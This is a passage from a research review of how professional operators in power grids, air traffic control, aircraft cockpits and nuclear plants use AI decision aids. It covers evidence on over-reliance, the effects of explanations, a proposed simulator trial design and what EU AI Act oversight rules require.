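RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has worked on AI support for its operators for years. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, proposed an assistant because operators have to handle more and more information and uncertainty. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, held a competition for AI agents that had to warn the operator when they had low confidence in their own actions. Each warning used up part of a limited attention budget, so an agent couldn't score well by warning all the time. This is a sensible way to discourage false alarms, but the operator's attention was only a number in the simulation, and real operators may ignore or misunderstand a warning.

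At least one aid, GridOptions, has reached a real control room, at the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT. It suggests plans to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid. It gives operators a range of plans, with evidence for and against each, rather than a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. It may do so, but they give no figures from operators, and they say that AI support in these control rooms is "still in its infancy". Planning hours ahead also gives operators more time to check advice than a sudden emergency would.

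AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, could provide better evidence. Its official report for the year to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* (CORDIS), lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. It also describes protocols for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience with the AI, but gives no results from operators. In February 2026, the project was still testing its software and planned to connect the components at RTE that April (AI4REALNET, 2026).

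Researchers have good reason to expect AI to give wrong advice on real grids. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that disturbances too small for a person to notice can cause errors in models trained on data, and that missing or incorrect data are common in real networks. Incorrect data could also mislead the operator and the AI in the same way, and a trial with clean data would not reveal this.

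The most recent evidence from grid operators is a survey of 15 Nordic operators, *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026). The operators reported that a more volatile power supply requires more active work to keep the grid in balance. They saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Earlier experiences with too many tools and outdated systems had contributed to their hesitation. The sample is very small, and the operators' attitudes don't show whether an aid would help or whether hesitant operators would reject good advice.

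### Air traffic control

Aids for air traffic controllers either warn of conflicts between aircraft or suggest how to resolve them.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports classic experiments on an aid that gave warnings to experienced, fully qualified controllers. They managed simulated traffic under Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had less workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

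This is good evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from a faulty aid. But the controllers detected one conflict less well, which doesn't mean they did worse with the aid overall. If the aid had missed that conflict, the controllers who also missed it made an omission error. Even one such error could be fatal, so an aid that improves average performance may still be unacceptable. The finding is about the aid's reliability and doesn't show whether the harm grows with heavier traffic.

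Lower workload is a bigger benefit in air traffic control than in most control rooms. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the main limit on how many aircraft an airspace can handle is how much traffic controllers can monitor. An aid that reduces workload could therefore let each controller handle more aircraft. But if airlines then fill the extra capacity, controllers may no longer be able to manage the traffic when the aid fails. An experiment that compares controllers with and without the aid at the same traffic level can't detect this risk.

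Newer research provides little evidence on how controllers perform with advice on resolving conflicts. *AIRHILT* (2025) presents a simulator for testing AI assistants with pilots and controllers. Its example assistant combines radio speech, camera images and aircraft positions, and uses a language model to help decide when to warn. The preliminary figures measure how quickly the assistant responds, not how people perform with it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to AI agents. This is useful for judging an agent's competence, but controllers can still misuse advice from a competent agent.

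### Aircraft cockpits

The most informative experiment with professionals is in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024). It studied diversions, in which pilots have to choose another airport because they can't land at the planned one. The participants were 32 airline pilots with a median of 2,500 flight hours, all but two of them first officers. They used a simulated Airbus A320 with the aid on a tablet beside it.

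Every pilot had a table of nearby airports with runway, weather and fuel information. Eight had only this table, without AI. Another eight also got up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. A third group got coloured hints about possible problems at each airport, starting in normal flight, but no recommendations. The last group got hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, but it weighed so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to work out why it ranked one airport above another.

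In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. All but two pilots chose it, with or without AI, so the AI had almost no room to improve the decision. But pilots in the three AI groups decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with only the table, though the 85-second gain, for recommendations alone, wasn't quite significant (p = 0.066).

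In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The aid recommended Casablanca, and the researchers expected pilots to resist because four other pilots had told them beforehand that they would rather stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. They chose it because it was about ten minutes closer. The scenario therefore couldn't test whether pilots reject good advice, but it showed that professionals can be wrong about what their colleagues would do in an emergency.

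Recommendations alone didn't save time in this scenario. Pilots in a hurry just checked the nearest airport, which they could do quickly from the table. Pilots who saw hints before getting a recommendation were 82 seconds faster than those who got only the recommendation, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.073).

In the third scenario, the aid gave flawed advice. Hamburg's airport closed, and the aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the aid didn't account for traffic. The researchers had told pilots that the aid used only the information in the table.

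| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| Table only, no AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues compared each AI group with the group that had only the table, and found significantly more over-reliance only in the group given recommendations alone (p = 0.02). They used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.04, and they made three such comparisons, so this evidence is only suggestive. The differences between the AI groups are even less certain, because six of eight against three of eight could easily be chance.

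The last column weakens the result further. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, not because of traffic. The difference in how many pilots gave traffic as a reason, five against two, is not significant (p = 0.31, two-sided). The recommendation may have stopped some pilots from thinking about traffic, or it may only have made Hanover look more attractive than Berlin. One pilot described the temptation: "ah okay, if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

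Half of the pilots who had hints but no recommendations also chose Hanover, so an aid can mislead professionals without recommending anything. The aid had marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots knew these runways were safe to use, but many found the red hard to ignore.

The pilots weren't in a hurry in this scenario, which makes their over-reliance more worrying than that of laboratory participants under time pressure. They could compare airports in detail, and the groups took about equally long to decide. But a poor choice would likely have led to delay and extra fuel use rather than an accident, because air traffic control would probably have told a real crew that Hanover was filling up. A second pilot might also have raised the issue.

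In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest advantage was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. As in the formaldehyde experiment, the simpler support did well in the hardest scenario. But the airport closure was hard because the aid had left out an important fact, not because pilots faced a flood of alarms.

### What expertise changes

Without an AI aid, professionals do better than students, but the gap can be modest. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, compared 20 professional reactor operators with 20 nuclear engineering students on a simplified reactor simulator. Participants used paper procedures with no AI aid, and each did three routine scenarios and three with a fault.

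The students made 0.009 errors per task and the operators 0.006 (p = 0.046). Even these low rates matter because a scenario consists of many tasks. If errors are independent, a student has about a 60% chance of making at least one error in 100 tasks, and an operator about 45%. The operators also reported lower workload and better situation awareness. They were slower than the students in routine scenarios but faster when something went wrong, taking roughly 3.4 seconds per task compared with the students' 4.7.

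Students who reported more workload also made more errors (a correlation of 0.49), but among operators the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant. An AI aid that reduces workload might therefore prevent more errors among novices than among professionals. However, the correlations don't show that workload caused the errors, and the operators made so few errors that a relationship would be harder to detect. The simulator was also much simpler than the control rooms the operators knew, so some of their experience may not have been useful.

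More years on the job don't necessarily widen the gap between students and operators. *Simulator experiments*, a study from the 1980s, compared nuclear crews whose supervisors had 25 to 114 months of experience in that role with crews whose supervisors had 1 to 17 months. The crews didn't differ significantly on four of five measures, and those with less experienced supervisors tended to finish tasks sooner. *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes that students can stand in for operators in research that looks for safety problems related to workload. This is useful because operators are hard to recruit, but students and operators may still respond differently to wrong advice.

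Experts know more, so they may spot wrong advice more often, but they may also trust their own judgement too much and reject right advice. The invented examples below use the earlier model of advice to show how much each effect would matter. They assume the aid is right 80% of the time.

| Operator | Success alone | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Success with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
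| Novice | 40% | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Expert who uses advice like the novice | 70% | 80% | 50% | 82% |
| Expert who spots more wrong advice | 70% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Expert who rejects more right advice | 70% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Expert who does both | 70% | 50% | 20% | 79% |

The aid raises the novice's chance of success by 34 percentage points, but it raises the chance of an expert who uses it in the same way by only 12. Experiments with students can therefore overstate how much an aid would help in a real control room. An expert who rejects more of the correct advice is hardly more likely than the novice to succeed with the aid, despite being far more likely to succeed alone.

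The experiments with professionals don't show which of these effects is stronger. Among the pilots who got only recommendations, the two who thought of Hanover's traffic had both ignored the recommendations and reasoned for themselves. This helped them because the recommendations were flawed, but pilots with the same habit would lose some of the benefit of a good aid. Metzger and Parasuraman's experienced controllers still did worse on one conflict. Neither experiment gave the same advice to novices, so it is unclear whether the professionals resisted it better than students would have.

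## How should support for the hardest situations be designed and tested?

Plant managers have to choose support for their operators before anyone knows how well professionals use AI advice in the hardest emergencies. Some design measures are still reasonable because they address problems researchers have already observed. But nobody seems to have shown that any of them makes professional operators more successful in complex emergencies, so a plant that relies on them should also test them.

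### Prioritise alarms before adding advice

In an alarm flood, operators lose time looking for the alarm that matters. Amazu and colleagues saw participants with the all-white alarm list choose alarms by trial and error, and some worked through the wrong procedure before finding the right one. Colouring alarms by importance shortens the search without committing the operator to a diagnosis. Colouring was also the only support that significantly lowered the error rate in the reactor scenario. Amazu and colleagues found that participants with coloured alarms also silenced more alarms in that scenario (p = 0.004), which at least reduces the noise.

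The main drawback is that engineers have to rank every alarm in advance, and an unusual fault can make a low-ranked alarm important. Amazu and colleagues recommend checking the arrangement after a few months of use to see which alarms often go off together. Colours can also cause accidents. One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue.

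Managers should introduce colour-coded alarm priorities before AI advice because they are cheaper and still work when the AI fails. A manager who adds the AI first may also credit it with a benefit that coloured alarms would have provided.

### Merge advice with the procedures

Some participants in the formaldehyde experiment thought the AI and the on-screen procedure disagreed, although the AI had only left out unnecessary steps. A merged display would avoid this by showing a single list. The AI would open the relevant procedure, mark the steps it considers unnecessary, and give the reason next to each one.

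Amazu and colleagues suggest that double-clicking an alarm should open its procedure and that names should match across the procedures and displays. They also suggest that steps that require waiting should specify how long, and that operators should get feedback on whether their actions are working. Such feedback might have helped participants who gave up on correct steps because they saw no effect.

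The evidence for merging is indirect. Licensed operators made fewer errors with Converse's computerised procedures, but that system gave no diagnoses, and the formaldehyde team never tested a merged display. Merging also carries a serious risk, because if the AI picks the wrong fault, it opens the wrong procedure, and the operator has no separate document that might reveal the mistake. The display should therefore hide differences in wording but show real disagreements. If the readings also fit another procedure, the operator needs to see the names of both procedures and the reading that would decide between them.

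Amazu and colleagues also recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and see the AI's suggestions only if they choose to. This rule is doubtful for emergencies because the AI's clearest benefit was speed, which depends on seeing the advice early. Judging first also didn't protect the physicians in the heart-sound study.

### Show when the aid is outside its limits

An aid can report high confidence in a wrong diagnosis if the real fault isn't in its model. Suppose the model includes only two faults, equally likely beforehand. The readings have a probability of 0.0001 under the first and 0.00001 under the second. The aid will then report the first fault with 91% confidence, although both explain the readings badly.

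If no known fault removes the conflict measured by the formaldehyde aid, the display could warn the operator that none explains the readings and direct them to the symptom-based procedures, which don't require a diagnosis.

Experiments on a related idea, showing users the aid's confidence, suggest that the benefits may be limited. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. They used this information, but it didn't improve their decisions overall. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.

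Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

One hypothesis is that a warning that no known fault fits the readings may work better than a confidence label, because it comes with an alternative course of action. The warning will miss some unfamiliar faults, since a new fault can produce the same readings as a familiar one. If the warning appears too often, operators will probably learn to ignore it.

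### Explain the advice, but not always during the emergency

Researchers call an aid transparent if it shows what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to help. The results were best when people had to accept or reject an aid's proposals. In three of the four experiments that measured this, transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and it didn't increase workload. Its effect on speed was mixed.

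The review counts results in each direction instead of estimating an average effect, because some experiments reported few statistics. Only four of the 17 experiments used people with relevant expertise, and in two of those the experts were car drivers.

The nuclear results are less consistent. According to *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it took over whole procedures. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that with whole procedures, operators became worse at detecting process deviations. The information was on separate displays, so operators may have had to divide their attention between the plant and the automation.

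A naval radar study shows more clearly how an aid can help even when its explanation doesn't. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, analysed data from 126 people who had to find one hostile ship among six. It either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. Participants moved their own ship, watched how the others responded, and decided when they had enough evidence. About a quarter of all ship movements were random, so a single move was weak evidence.

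From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants also saw a reason, such as that the ship had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. With the aid, participants' accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, and they needed about 16 moves instead of 20. The aid alone was right 87% of the time.

The explanation made no significant difference to accuracy or the number of moves. People followed 74% of wrong advice with it and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The explanation slightly increased their trust in the aid (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 without it) but didn't make them better at spotting errors.

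Patton and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants may not have needed the explanation, because when they chose the right ship they also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. Or they may have been too busy remembering earlier moves to use it. They did seem to read it, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, up from 1.7 seconds on the previous move. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons because it never varied how much participants had to remember.

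Time pressure is another reason for caution, because an operator has to finish in time as well as avoid mistakes. The same explanation can therefore help in one emergency and hurt in another. As an invented example, suppose reading an explanation lowers the probability of a mistake from 0.30 to 0.20 but takes time. In a slow event, the delay raises the probability of running out of time from 0.02 to 0.03, but the chance of success still rises from 69% to 78%. In an alarm flood, the delay raises the probability of running out of time from 0.20 to 0.32, and the chance of success falls from 56% to 54%.

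A situation's complexity alone is no reason to leave explanations out of decision support. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, showed 34 ship navigators the output of a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding workload, and offset the effect of complex traffic on how well they understood the system's reasoning. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. Explanations may therefore be most useful in complex situations that develop slowly.

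An explanation can save time if it replaces work the operator has to do anyway. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, a more transparent display made students' decisions faster and more accurate. It showed how conditions such as the environment would affect each vehicle, which the students would otherwise have had to work out. However, extra information may not replace a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

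Operators can also learn how an aid works before they need it. Pharmer and colleagues credit a briefing on how their ship-navigation aid worked with making students more willing to follow it. The evidence is weak because they compared these students with those in an earlier experiment and had also changed how the aid made its recommendations. But a briefing takes no time during an emergency. A sensible compromise is to teach the aid's logic in training and, during an alarm flood, show only the one or two readings that would prove its diagnosis wrong.

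### Divide the work

Most aids do the same diagnosis as the operator, who then has to decide which diagnosis to believe. Giving the AI and the operator different jobs reduces some of the need to choose between diagnoses. In the reactor scenario, for example, the AI could track the reactor's temperature, predict how much time the operator has, and group alarms that come from the same fault. The operator would call the supervisor, decide on the cooling, and check whether it was working.

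The negative synergy in the pooled experiments is a good reason to try such an arrangement, but not evidence that it works. The radar study weakly supports it, because the aid helped people find the right ship, and people were good at recognising the behaviour of the ship they had found. These skills aren't fully separate, though, because people often find the ship by recognising its behaviour.

Dividing the work creates new ways to fail. An operator who never groups alarms may not notice when the AI groups them wrongly, and each side may depend on information the other has missed. Designers should therefore give the AI tasks whose results operators can check quickly. Forecasting temperature is a good candidate because operators can compare the forecast with the next few readings.

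### Practise without the aid

Patton and colleagues hoped that their aid would free people to learn the task, but accuracy was lower in the last two trials, after they removed the aid, than in the first eight unaided trials (p = 0.01). People who had seen explanations got 50% right and the others 39%, but this difference wasn't significant.

These results show that using an aid doesn't necessarily teach people to manage without it. They don't prove that an aid destroys expertise, because two trials are very little evidence and the participants had never been skilled at the task. For professional operators, the obvious remedy is regular simulator sessions with the aid switched off. In other sessions, the aid should give plausible but wrong advice or stop working halfway through an emergency.

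These sessions take simulator time, and no study in this area shows how many are enough. They should focus on diagnosis in hard scenarios. Operators also need retraining when an update changes the aid or the wording on the screen, as Amazu and colleagues recommend.

### A trial for one plant

A useful trial would start with twelve simulated faults, four at each of three levels of complexity. Engineers would grade complexity from the equipment and the procedure before any crew tried the faults. At each level, operators should be able to fix two faults from the control room and only contain the other two. The trial could then separate the effect of complexity from the effect of being unable to fix a fault from the control room, which the formaldehyde experiment couldn't do.

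Professional crews would then face these faults under all eight combinations of coloured or plain alarms, paper or on-screen procedures, and AI or no AI. This would let researchers estimate the effect of the AI with each type of alarm and procedure, including AI with paper procedures, which the formaldehyde experiment did not include. A plant that would never go back to plain alarms could leave them out and test four combinations.

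Crews remember faults, so each crew should face each fault only once. With eight crews, researchers can rotate the combinations to test every fault once with every combination, in 96 runs. They should choose the rotation at random and vary the order of the faults, so that the hardest ones don't always come last. Crews would need to practice with every kind of support beforehand, which would take substantial time.

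The analysis should include the term that the formaldehyde regression seems to have lacked:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × complexity + b₃ × AI × complexity + …

Here p is the probability of success, and b₃ measures how the AI's effect changes with complexity. The remaining terms account for the other kinds of support and for differences between crews and between faults. Because b₃ is based on odds, the same value can mean different changes in the success rate. Doubling the odds raises success from 50% to 67%, but from 90% to only 95%. The main result should therefore be the success rate with and without the AI at each level of complexity, with confidence intervals and the raw counts. Speed, workload and situation awareness would be secondary. Researchers should also avoid questioning crews during an alarm flood, which some participants in the formaldehyde experiment found intrusive.

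Researchers should also test the AI alone on every fault, with a program carrying out its recommendations in the simulator. Because these tests need no crew, researchers can repeat them many times with slightly different readings. The results would show how reliable the AI is at each level of complexity, and whether crews with the AI do better than the AI alone.

Some runs with the AI need wrong advice at every level, preferably errors that the AI made when it ran alone. Researchers can include more errors than crews would normally meet and correct for this afterwards:

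success with the AI = r × success when it is right + (1 − r) × success when it is wrong

Suppose crews succeed 80% of the time with right advice, 40% with wrong advice and 70% with no AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, crews using it succeed 76% of the time, so it helps. If it is right only 60% of the time, their success rate falls to 64%, so it does harm. Adjusting test results this way for the AI's accuracy in the real plant isn't perfect, because crews who see many errors in testing may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be in the plant.

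The biggest obstacle is finding enough crews. Eight crews provide only 16 runs with the AI and 16 without at each level, but detecting the 21-point gap discussed earlier takes about 86 of each. That would require at least 43 crews, and probably more because runs by the same crew aren't independent. One plant could collect the data over several years with new faults each time, or share the trial with plants that have the same control room. A smaller trial would still be worth running to find serious design flaws, but a non-significant result wouldn't show that the AI is safe.

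### Why an average can hide harm

In this invented example, an aid helps in easy and medium events but does harm in the rare hard ones.

| Complexity | Events | Successes without the aid | Successes with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 855 (95%) | 882 (98%) |
| Medium | 90 | 72 (80%) | 81 (90%) |
| High | 10 | 5 (50%) | 2 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 932 (93.2%) | 965 (96.5%) |

The aid prevents 36 failures in the easier events and causes three in the hard ones, so the average success rate improves by more than three percentage points. But the aid does more harm than good if a failure in a hard event does more than twelve times as much damage as one in an easier event.

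A test on typical events would probably not show how well the support works in the hardest situations. Hard events make up one in 100 on average, so about 37% of random samples of 100 events would contain none. Researchers have to include far more hard events than operators normally meet and report the results for those events separately.

### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. These requirements support several of the measures above, especially showing when an aid is outside its limits. But a system that is easy to override can still make crews less successful. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since physicians with training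 in AI often followed wrong advice.

A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes into use, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance and that suit its purpose. Neither article requires results by complexity level or explicitly rules out an overall average. A provider could still set a separate threshold for hard events, and the requirement that systems perform consistently is a good argument for doing so.

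According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Infrastructure systems in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

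Many operator aids may not count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald explain that under draft guidelines from 2026, an infrastructure system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects physical safety, which excludes tools that only support or inform people. The infrastructure category covers electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure, so an aid in a chemical plant would have to qualify in some other way.

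In its draft examples for power grids, the European Commission classifies two similar tools differently. It treats a tool that warns a grid control centre of likely outages as not high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options, but it lists a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown as high-risk, although both leave the decision to a person. This distinction is a poor way to separate safe aids from dangerous ones, because wrong advice can cause an accident even if the operator carries it out.

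Nuclear guidance comes closer to the trial described here. NUREG-0711, the NRC's 2012 review model for control-room design, calls for tests of the complete control room in a simulator, with scenarios that include difficult tasks and high workload. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for developers to define the conditions in which a system should work and to monitor whether it stays within them. Neither document makes approval depend on a separate success rate for each level of complexity, so a plant's managers will have to add that requirement to their own acceptance test if they want it.
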